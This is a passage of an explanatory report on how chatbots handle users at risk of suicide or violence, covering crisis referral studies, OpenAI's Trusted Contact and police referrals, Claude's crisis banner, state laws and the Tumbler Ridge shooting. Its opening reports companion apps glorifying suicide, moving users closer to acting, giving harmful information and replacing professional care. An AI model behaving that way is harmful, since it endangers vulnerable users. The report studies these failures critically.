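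The gap widened when the user had a plan. The three Character.AI characters fully recognized the risk in 62 to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17 to 28% of those about planning. In 170 of the 240 planning conversations with companion apps, the app glorified suicide, moved the user closer to acting or gave harmful information. By contrast, GPT-5.5's share of conversations with five or more harmful behaviours fell from 23% to 10% at this stage.

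These rates depend on labels from a single model, GPT-5.4. Six experts reviewed the definitions it used, but that doesn't establish how accurately it applied them. It may also detect more harm when the user's words are more explicit. Liao and colleagues tested the public apps instead of the underlying models, so they can't tell whether training, hidden instructions or product design caused the harm.

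### Referral or continued conversation

Experts disagree about whether a chatbot should quickly direct a user in crisis to human help or keep talking and ask follow-up questions. One argument for quick referral is that, as Vowels and colleagues point out, a clinical service can start emergency procedures, arrange a handover and check on the person later. A general-purpose chatbot usually can't verify where the user is, contact a suitable service or find out whether help arrived. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* adds that chatbots aren't subject to the ethical codes and reporting laws that bind human therapists.

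A long conversation can also take the place of professional care. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) criticizes chatbots for continuing the conversation instead of handing the user off to human care. Liao and colleagues' results support that concern, since of the harmful behaviours in the companion apps, replacing professional care increased most once the user had a plan. Each extra turn also gives a model another chance to make a mistake, and models often get worse as conversations go on.

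One reason for the model to continue the conversation is that a sudden referral can feel like rejection. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, argue that withdrawing after someone discloses suicidal thoughts can feel stigmatizing and discourage them from seeking help again. Many people confide in chatbots because they expect privacy and no judgement. The researchers also cite evidence that treatments that address suicide directly work better than those that avoid it. Continuing the conversation may give a suicidal impulse time to pass and may reinforce an isolated person's decision to seek help.

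To see whether a chatbot withdraws, Judd and colleagues had 43 clinicians and trainees play clients who disclosed one more risk factor in each message, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The clinicians rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in 2025. Nearly all the replies expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, and 41% named a specific resource. Only 14% invited the user to keep talking about the problem. When the latest disclosure was past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. The model withdrew even though it became more likely to acknowledge the risk over the same turns.

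The study tested only one model, with five orderings of the risk factors, and newer models may behave differently. It also didn't measure how users felt or what they did next. Most of the evidence that direct conversation helps comes from clinical care, where the person asking can also act on the answer.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. VERA-MH's criteria for best practice include both a direct question and a route to human help. Asking can reveal whether the user has a plan, which giving a phone number alone would not, and the user may then need help that the chatbot can't provide. They still disagree mostly about which should come first and how long the conversation should continue.

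The reply should depend on how serious the danger is. If Ruth says she intends to die tonight, the chatbot should first give her the crisis line, then stay in the conversation while she contacts it. Ending the chat automatically would leave her alone while she is in danger. If she says she sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up, the chatbot has time to ask how often she feels this way, what has changed and who else knows, and to help her plan a call to her doctor. In either case, it should keep the crisis line's number in view so she doesn't have to scroll back to find it.

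## Crisis lines, trusted contacts and parents

A chatbot can show Ruth the number of a crisis line, but she still has to call it, so some companies also offer to alert someone the user knows. A growing number of American states have laws about what a chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May 2026, for adults with a ChatGPT account. It works in six steps:

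1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept it.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to begin.
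5. A small team of trained staff reviews the case. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short notice by email, text message or in the app.

The notice contains no part of the conversation. The sample notice in OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a way that may be a serious concern, and asks them to check in. It adds that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe.

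### Where the steps can fail

The feature does nothing for users who haven't named anyone, and many may not know they can. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that the reporter, an editor and several other users they asked had never seen ChatGPT mention it. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When she asked the chatbot by voice, it replied that she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after she corrected it.

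OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts and seem very distressed. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no figures. NPR checked with only a handful of people, so we can't tell from its report how many users have heard of the feature.

It is better to suggest adding a trusted contact before someone is in distress. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the steps simple but told NPR they might be harder to follow if she were very upset. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, wasn't sure that a chatbot could get people past barriers such as the belief that they are a burden.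 Ruth's obvious choice of contact, for example, is her sister, whom she doesn't want to burden.

Naming a contact has no effect if that person declines the invitation or lets it expire. The feature covers only personal accounts, so it won't help someone who confides in ChatGPT through a shared workspace at their job. OpenAI describes what it looks for as self-harm in the announcement and as suicide on the help page, so it's unclear whether someone who injures themselves without wanting to die would trigger the feature.

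The warning in step 4 gives users a chance to tell the contact themselves. It could also lead them to stop writing, or to continue in another company's chatbot. Because the warning comes before the human review, users flagged by the software by mistake also receive it, even if the reviewers then decide not to alert the contact.

Someone who is about to act may do so within an hour, and OpenAI's one-hour figure is only a target. The contact then has to see the message. They may be asleep or in another country, and the notice has too little detail for them to judge whether to phone in the morning or drive over now. OpenAI says that removing a contact through its support staff can take up to a week, so the message may also go to someone who no longer wants the role. The company says the feature is not an emergency service.

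These losses multiply. In the earlier example of a million users, 1,500 were in danger. If 5% of them have a trusted contact, that is 75 people. If the software flags 80% of those 75, reviewers approve 90% of the flags and 70% of the contacts read the notice in time, 38 people get a call from someone they trust. A perfect detector would raise that to 47, while doubling the number of people with a contact would raise it to 76. The percentages are invented, but as long as few people enrol, telling users about the feature will help more than improving the detector.

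Enrolling more people also requires more reviewers. If 5% of 800 million weekly users had a trusted contact and the software wrongly flagged 1% of them each week, reviewers would have 400,000 false flags to read. At five minutes each, this would take about 830 full-time staff. OpenAI calls its team small, so either far fewer people have enrolled or the software flags far fewer of them. A stricter threshold would explain fewer flags, but the software would then also miss more people in danger.

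### Notices to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of an earlier system for teenagers, which OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* announced in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. The table compares the two systems, using the current rules in OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| | Trusted Contact | Notices to parents |
|---|---|---|
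| Who it covers | Adults | Teenagers with a linked account |
| How it starts | The user names someone, who must accept | Parent and teenager link accounts; notices are then on by default |
| What can lead to a notice | Talk of suicide or self-harm | Signs of serious self-harm, or a ban for conversations about violence |
| Human review | Yes | Yes |
| Warning to the user first | Yes | Not among the steps OpenAI lists |
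| Access to conversations | None | None |
| How the user can leave | Remove the contact in settings | Unlink the accounts, which OpenAI reports to the parent |

Unlinking the accounts can be a warning sign, but many healthy sixteen-year-olds would do the same. The notices stop when OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older. A young person who has just left home then has nobody linked to the account unless they set up a trusted contact.

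OpenAI accepts that some of these notices will be false alarms, and argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. That is reasonable when the parent responds with a quiet conversation, but much less so when the parent is the reason for the teenager's distress. Reviewers can't influence what happens at home by sending a notice without details. In 2025, OpenAI was also still working out when to contact emergency services if it couldn't reach a parent. Earlier that year, it had said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

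Character.AI had already introduced similar parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was instead blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm and disordered eating with teenagers, and directing the teenagers to expert resources. This prevents the chatbot from giving a dangerous answer, but it also ends the conversation just as a teenager has begun to confide in the chatbot.

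### Claude's crisis banner

Anthropic uses a separate classifier to decide when to show Claude users a crisis banner. Anthropic describes the classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai. The banner lets users call a helpline, chat with a trained person or find services in their country. ThroughLine, which keeps a directory of verified helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the banner's list of services. For example, users in the United States see the 988 Lifeline, and those in Britain see the Samaritans.

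Under Anthropic's published protocol, the classifier covers users who may be having suicidal thoughts, users who want to help someone else, and fiction in which suicide or self-harm is a major theme. The man worried about his roommate should therefore see the banner, as should a novelist writing a story about suicide. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the company would rather offer support nobody needs than miss someone who could use it. This makes sense under the cost rule for thresholds, because a user can dismiss a banner in a second.

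Once the banner has appeared, it won't appear again for about two hours. This avoids interrupting people repeatedly, but the banner could then be missing when someone needs it. If a remark about sleepless nights triggered the banner at nine o'clock and Ruth wrote about her sister at half past, she wouldn't see it again, and any new mention of a helpline would have to come from Claude's reply.

Anthropic doesn't pass anything on to the helplines, so they can't see the conversation or tell who has come from Claude. Ruth would have to explain everything again to a stranger. The banner also links to a tool from the nonprofit Koko for writing a safety plan, a short list of personal warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. Writing the plan takes about five minutes, and the tool is meant for calmer moments as well as crises.

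The post that describes the classifier doesn't give its sensitivity or specificity, so it doesn't show how many people in danger never see the banner. The post's percentages measure how often Claude replied appropriately, with no banner involved. On single messages with a clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 98.6% of the time. In longer conversations it did so in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also had the models take over real conversations that earlier versions had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of them and Opus 4.1 in 36%. Anthropic has since replaced both models.

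In an outside check by Common Sense Media (2026), when testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude showed crisis resources, including a way to call or text 988 directly, and kept addressing the crisis when they tried to change the subject. This is encouraging, but the check has the same gap, because testers who are trying to signal a crisis are easier to recognize than someone like Ruth, who isn't.

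### Facebook's earlier system

Facebook began doing something similar in 2017, using software to find posts and live videos that suggested suicidal thoughts. Human reviewers checked what the software found and could show the user sources of help or contact local emergency services. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year.

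That number shows that such a system can run on a huge service, but not how many of the 3,500 were in danger, how many would have been found anyway, or what happened to them afterwards. Facebook could also use worried comments from friends as evidence, since they could see many of the posts, whereas nobody else reads a conversation with ChatGPT.

### What the law requires

California and New York were the first states to require crisis protocols for companion chatbots. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars companies from offering these chatbots without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Companies must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made and how they detect and respond to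 suicidal thoughts.

New York's law addresses detection more directly. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a copy of the full law, does not require figures to be reported.

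More states have followed. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve such laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help. The table compares four of them. The entries for Oregon and Washington come from *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), and the other two come from the statutes themselves.

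| | California | New York | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | Yes | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Standard for detection | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts | "Reasonable efforts" | "Evidence-based methods" | "Reasonable methods" |
| If the user stays at risk after a referral | No further duty | No further duty | Additional intervention, based on clinical best practice | No further duty |
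| Yearly count of referrals | Sent to the state, which publishes it | None | Published by the company | Published by the company |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured people can sue | Injured people can sue under consumer law |

Some state laws cover more than suicide. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Rhode Island include harm to others, while Georgia and Washington include eating disorders. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado and Georgia, like Oregon, require a plan for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

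It isn't always clear which chatbots these laws cover. New York's definition requires that a system remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue, and it exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California's definition requires only that a chatbot be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Gluck thinks that definition may cover general assistants and tutors.

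Two laws from autumn 2026 add rules for minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California will require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and that companies could be liable if they fail to act. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and OpenAI supported it. As Lecher describes it, the duty begins when the chatbot detects a threat, so a company whose chatbot misses more threats would have fewer alerts to send.

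New York's newer law could make detection harder. It takes effect in January 2027, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits features for minors that use information about a user's mental health from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago. Read literally, this would rule out notes like OpenAI's safety summaries. The law also prohibits unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A company could argue that asking a teenager about suicide after a worrying remark is a direct response, but a cautious lawyer might prefer the chatbot not to ask. The attorney general can write rules that settle both points, and the older duty to detect suicidal thoughts remains in force.

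### How well a system must detect

None of the four laws in the table sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum rate of false alarms. California's statute doesn't define "evidence-based", and Gluck notes that Oregon's leaves "additional intervention" undefined. A company could cite studies of the Columbia scale as evidence, but those results don't apply to software that infers answers to the scale's questions from messages about a cover letter.

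The yearly counts won't fill this gap. The detector in the report's first worked example flagged 11,185 users, including 1,200 of the 1,500 in danger. A program that picked 11,185 of the million users at random would produce the same number of referrals but reach only about 17 of the 1,500. Counts also depend on policy. A company that shows its banner to novelists will report more referrals than one that doesn't, even if both have the same number of users in danger.

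An earlier version of California's bill would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. It also called for regular independent audits. The final law requires neither the counts nor the audits. An auditor could have run labelled conversations through each company's detector and published its sensitivity and specificity. The public would have learned far more from those figures than from the number of referrals.

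### Whether bringing people in reduces harm

The case for these measures rests mostly on research about human support in general. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects people against suicide, and Anthropic's help page refers to studies in which crisis counselling reduced distress. Both are good reasons to try the measures, but the benefits depend on reaching a friend or counsellor, and a banner or notice may not put someone in touch with either.

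NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a case in which a referral wasn't enough. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts over several months but hid them from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. ChatGPT recommended the 988 line, but it is unclear whether she called. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Nobody can tell from one case whether she would have agreed to name a friend to be alerted, or whether an alert would have saved her.

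Some evidence suggests that people at risk want this kind of help. In focus groups held by Whiteside's organization, people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they already belonged to support groups, so they may be more willing to involve others than someone who has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts.

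The companies could publish much more without revealing anything about individuals. For Trusted Contact, useful figures would include how many users have a confirmed contact, how many flags reviewers reject, how long reviews take and how many notices go out. OpenAI could ask contacts a few days after a notice whether they had reached the person and whether the concern was justified. Their answers would give a rough positive predictive value for the whole system. Missed cases are harder to count, but families, friends and coroners sometimes find the conversations after a death, as Rottenberg's best friend did. A company could then check whether its software had flagged them.

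Suicides are too rare to serve as the main test. Suppose a company showed a random half of its users a prompt to name a contact, that this led an extra 10% of them to do so, and that having a contact cut a person's risk of suicide by a fifth. Suicides in the prompted half would fall by only 2%. At a yearly suicide rate of 0.01%, a one-year trial would need nearly 400 million people in each half to detect that difference reliably, and death records for all of them.

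A trial could measure something more common, such as whether people who saw the prompt later spoke to a friend, a doctor or a helpline about how they felt. It could compare two versions of a banner, since a company could hardly withhold helpline numbers from people who might be about to die. If each version had its own link, helplines could count how many people arrived from each one and stayed to talk. They could also ask callers how distressed they were at the start and end of the conversation. Helplines could do both without seeing what anyone had written to the chatbot.

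## Reporting threats of violence to the police

A crisis line can help a user who is thinking about suicide, but it can't protect someone a user plans to attack. When a user seems likely to hurt others, an AI company may report the case to the police, whether or not the user agrees.

### From flag to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a ChatGPT conversation can reach the police. OpenAI published it in April, two months after a mass shooting in Canada by someone whose ChatGPT account the company had banned but not reported.

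| Stage | Who or what decides | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists | A flag, or nothing |
| First review | Trained staff, who read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time | Dismissal, a ban or a closer look |
| Investigation | Staff using structured criteria, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | A report to the police, or none |

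OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Suppose the software flags a conversation in which Colin complained about a former manager for a week and then asked how to find out which days someone works in the office. A reviewer who saw only the question would dismiss it, but OpenAI's reviewers can also read the complaints, so they might send the case to investigators. The investigators would have to decide how likely Colin is to attack the former manager, and how soon.

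The reviewers judge both whether a user has broken OpenAI's rules and whether the user is dangerous. Breaking the rules can lead to a ban, which the user can appeal. Most bans for violence don't lead to a report to the police. A ban would stop Colin from using his account, but it wouldn't warn his manager.

OpenAI has treated self-harm differently. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", to respect users' privacy. The April 2026 post neither repeats nor withdraws that statement. It mentions the police only for harm to others, and describes crisis resources and notices to parents or trusted contacts for users at risk of self-harm. The policy therefore probably still holds, at least for adults, although "currently" left OpenAI free to change it.

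It makes sense to handle suicide risk differently from threats to others, because a suicidal user can accept help that a chatbot offers, whereas the target of a planned attack usually doesn't know about the danger. But some users threaten both themselves and others. If a reviewer treats such a conversation as a self-harm case because most of it is about wanting to die, the police may never learn of the threat to other people.

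### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in British Columbia. A later lawsuit, described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning". *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended reporting it to the police. The company's leadership overruled them because the conversations didn't meet its threshold for a report.

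OpenAI banned the account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning". The teenager opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered that account only after the authorities released her name.

On February 10, 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

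O'Leary wrote her letter 16 days later. She said OpenAI had brought in outside experts several months earlier to help refine its criteria for contacting the police. Under the revised criteria, investigators can report a user who hasn't mentioned a target, the means or the timing. She added that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would report it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April.

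It is still unclear who decided not to report to the police. Lawsuits filed in September allege that OpenAI's investigators had found a credible threat to real people, and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. No court has tested these claims.

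### What failed at Tumbler Ridge

The failure seems to have been in the decision rule rather than the detector. Software flagged one account among hundreds of millions eight months before the attack, and people read the conversations. The case went no further because it was judged not to meet the threshold for a report, so a more sensitive classifier would not have changed the outcome in June.

But detection failed later, when OpenAI's system for recognizing banned users who return missed the second account. The ban may even have made the user harder to monitor, because it closed the only account that OpenAI's staff knew about. A company that bans someone without telling anybody else should therefore expect to lose track of them.

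The lesson about the decision rule could also partly reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The best evidence against this is that some employees wanted to call the police in June 2025, before anyone knew what would follow. However, outsiders don't know how often the same employees recommended reporting users who then committed no violence. OpenAI's statement that its new criteria would cover the account is weaker evidence, because the company judged this after eight people had died.

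Outsiders can't check the conversations either. Weichel reported in September that OpenAI had denied British Columbia's request for them (*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI has also asked a court to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed, according to McIntyre (*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

OpenAI may have been right that an attack wasn't imminent, since the shooting came eight months later. If so, staff applied the imminence requirement properly, and the requirement itself kept the case from the police. The revised criteria no longer require a stated target, means or timing, but they still require an imminent risk. Under these criteria, reviewers would have reported the case in June 2025 only if they had stretched "imminent" to cover many months or had believed an attack was closer than it was.

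Whether OpenAI should have reported the account depends on what share of similar accounts lead to violence. Suppose a missed mass shooting is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless police visit. To minimize expected harm, the company should report any user with more than about a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack that the police could prevent. Reporting was clearly right if one in 200 similar accounts led to such an attack, but OpenAI's decision not to report was reasonable, despite the outcome, if only one in 20,000 did.

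A threshold of 0.1% would mean reporting many people who would never have carried out such an attack, including 999 of every 1,000 who only just reached it. It is also unclear what the police would have done with a report in June. To prevent the shooting, as British Columbia's lawsuit asserts one phone call could have done, they would have had to find something they could act on eight months ahead.

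OpenAI could test for hindsight bias by giving independent assessors 200 old accounts that its software had flagged for violence, including the shooter's, with names and outcomes removed, and asking which they would report. If they chose hers and five others, the signs were clear at the time, but if they chose hers and 150 others, her account stands out mainly because of what she did later.

### More than 200 reports in three months

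On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, or about 15 a week. If ChatGPT still had the 800 million weekly users it had a year earlier, OpenAI reported about one in 50 million of them each week.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it published little that would let anyone check. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists some of the missing figures:

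- which countries and agencies received the reports
- how many concerned a threat to a particular person
- how many led to arrests or charges
- how many reports OpenAI made in earlier quarters
- how many users or conversations the reports came from

The figures for earlier quarters would show whether OpenAI reports more people now that it has changed its criteria. The outcomes could be used to estimate roughly how many reports were right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave no count of banned accounts. None of these figures would include the people OpenAI should have reported but didn't. To find some of them, OpenAI could check whether people charged with serious attacks had ChatGPT accounts, as it did after Tumbler Ridge.

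OpenAI already publishes detailed counts of its reports of suspected child exploitation. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter as its reports of violence. American law requires companies to report child exploitation but lets them decide whether to report threats. Child exploitation material is also easier to recognize, because software can match a file against known images, whereas someone has to judge whether a threat is serious.

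OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. The report will include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but the company hasn't said which data.

### Cases in Florida and Brazil

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he listed places she often went and described where he would wait for her. He also claimed to have bought guns, although his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida. He pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation, including two with an electronic monitor.

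The process works best in cases like this one, where the man named a target, a means and a deadline. Even a rule that required all three would have covered him, so his conviction doesn't show whether the revised criteria work for people who leave those details out. OpenAI's announcement links to a report about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which may be the same case.

OpenAI also links to a report about a disputed case in Brazil. As Rijo describes it, the authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

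His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious gap, because investigators need both sides of the conversation. A violent sentence can mean something different if the chatbot had just proposed a story, asked a leading question or encouraged the user. The replies could also strengthen the case against him, for instance if ChatGPT had urged him to stop and he kept planning.

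The two cases show that OpenAI's referrals can lead to arrests, but not how many attacks the company has prevented, because nobody knows whether either man would have carried one out. OpenAI also chose which reports to link to, so readers can't infer much from them about its other referrals.

### Ending chats automatically

OpenAI also plans to act before a case is serious enough for the police. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will be able to close a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on badly hurting someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the user's account. OpenAI said in October that these and other new safeguards would begin rolling out within weeks.

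Ending a chat stops the model from feeding an obsession with more answers, and it doesn't have to wait for a reviewer. But it ends any chance to calm the person down or find out what they mean. Someone terrified by their own violent thoughts may take being cut off as confirmation that they are dangerous. A person who intends harm can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, or switch to another company's chatbot.

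The effect will depend on how well the software distinguishes fixation from legitimate interest. OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs or published a false-positive rate. A crime novelist can spend months on one murder, and a historian years on one massacre. They would lose an afternoon's work if their chat was ended, so the threshold for ending a chat can be lower than the one for calling the police. The last message should still include where to get help, since some of the users who are cut off will be in danger themselves.

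Two related changes affect ChatGPT's replies during a chat. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. It will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even when the details are available elsewhere online. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, notes that people can still ask how attacks affected victims and how to spot warning signs. The second change applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so it covers dangerous users without having to detect them. However, it also gives worse answers to everyone studying these attacks.

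OpenAI already notifies parents when it bans a linked teenager's account over violence, and it is working on a similar notice for pauses.

### How many reviewers the process needs

The first review and the investigation both depend on people having time to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. OpenAI itself referred to "a small team" in August 2025. It hasn't published how many reviewers it has or how long flagged conversations wait for review.

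Reviewing flagged conversations could require a large staff, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one in a million of 800 million weekly users, or 800 people, is planning an attack. The software flags 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. The reviewers then receive 640 true flags and about 80,000 false ones each week. At five minutes per flag, the reviews would take 168 full-time staff.

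Hard cases take far longer than five minutes. About a dozen people looked at the Tumbler Ridge account. If each had spent an hour on it, reviewing 20 such cases a week would require six more full-time staff.

When reviewers fall behind, a company can hire more of them, raise the software's threshold for flagging conversations, or let flags wait. With a higher threshold, reviewers will miss some dangerous conversations. Long waits are especially harmful when the company calls the police only about imminent risks, since the attack may come before anyone reads the conversation. The software could rank flags by urgency, but the ranking would work poorly for people like Colin, who never mention a weapon or a date.

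### The duty to warn

American courts have long dealt with a similar problem in psychotherapy. In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her two months later.

After a therapy patient killed Tatiana Tarasoff, her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The duty also applies if the therapist didn't recognize the danger but should have by the standards of the profession. Depending on the case, reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or something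 else. Many other states later adopted some version of this duty, often called the duty to warn. California's legislature has since limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

Mark Stacey, who lost his wife in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, wants the court to apply similar reasoning to OpenAI. McIntyre reports Stacey's argument that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter, so the company had to act on its reviewers' warnings. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

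OpenAI's reviewers are more like the psychologist in the Tarasoff case than the chatbot is, because they are trained people who learned of a possible danger that the potential victims knew nothing about. OpenAI already has criteria, expert advisers and a channel to the police, so it could comply with a duty to use them without building anything new. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that without regulation, the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from the product.

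But a reviewer knows much less than a therapist. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant and will often see the patient again, while a reviewer has only text from a stranger who may be writing fiction or using a false name. The court in *Tarasoff* also based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and a reviewer has no such relationship with the user. Patients who know that their therapist may have to report a threat can decide what to say, but users may not know that anyone could read their chats.

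The standard of what a professional should have recognized would be especially hard to apply to a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users, which will always miss some threats that look obvious afterwards. A court could limit the duty to cases in which human reviewers concluded that a user was dangerous. That would cover Tumbler Ridge if the plaintiffs' account is correct, but it would also give companies a reason to review fewer conversations or to discourage staff from writing down their conclusions.

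Liability could also lead to too many reports. If families can sue a company for not reporting a threat, but people it wrongly reports can't sue it, its lawyers will tell it to report every doubtful case. Tennessee's rule that schools must report any threat of mass violence led to a 13-year-old being held in a cell for a joke. Each needless report also exposes a private conversation to the police, which is part of a wider objection to surveillance.

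### What the law requires now

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, March 2026) says that American law currently allows these reports but doesn't require them. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies from giving the government the contents of customers' messages. It makes an exception when a company believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Because the exception covers only emergencies, it is risky for a company to lower its reporting threshold very far. A 0.1% chance of an attack some months from now might justify a report under the cost rule but would be hard to call an emergency.

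Van Dort proposes a mandatory system modelled on the one for child exploitation. Companies would send serious threats to a central tipline, and independent experts would decide which ones to pass on to the police. Under the child exploitation law, a company must report material as soon as reasonably possible once it has actual knowledge of it, and large companies face fines of up to $850,000 if they don't. That law lets companies choose whether to include the complete communication. A law on threats would have to require them to include it to prevent the problem alleged in the Brazilian case.

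A tipline would take the final decision away from the company and give police one source of reports instead of many. It would also let the experts compare cases from different chatbots, which might help when a banned user moves to a competitor. However, the experts would still face the problem that few of the cases are real threats. The child exploitation law doesn't require companies to look for the material, so a similar law on threats wouldn't cover threats a company never detects.

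The European Union requires large online platforms to inform the authorities promptly when they find content that suggests a serious threat to someone's life or safety. Lawmakers designed that rule for services that host and share users' posts, so it may not cover private conversations with a chatbot.

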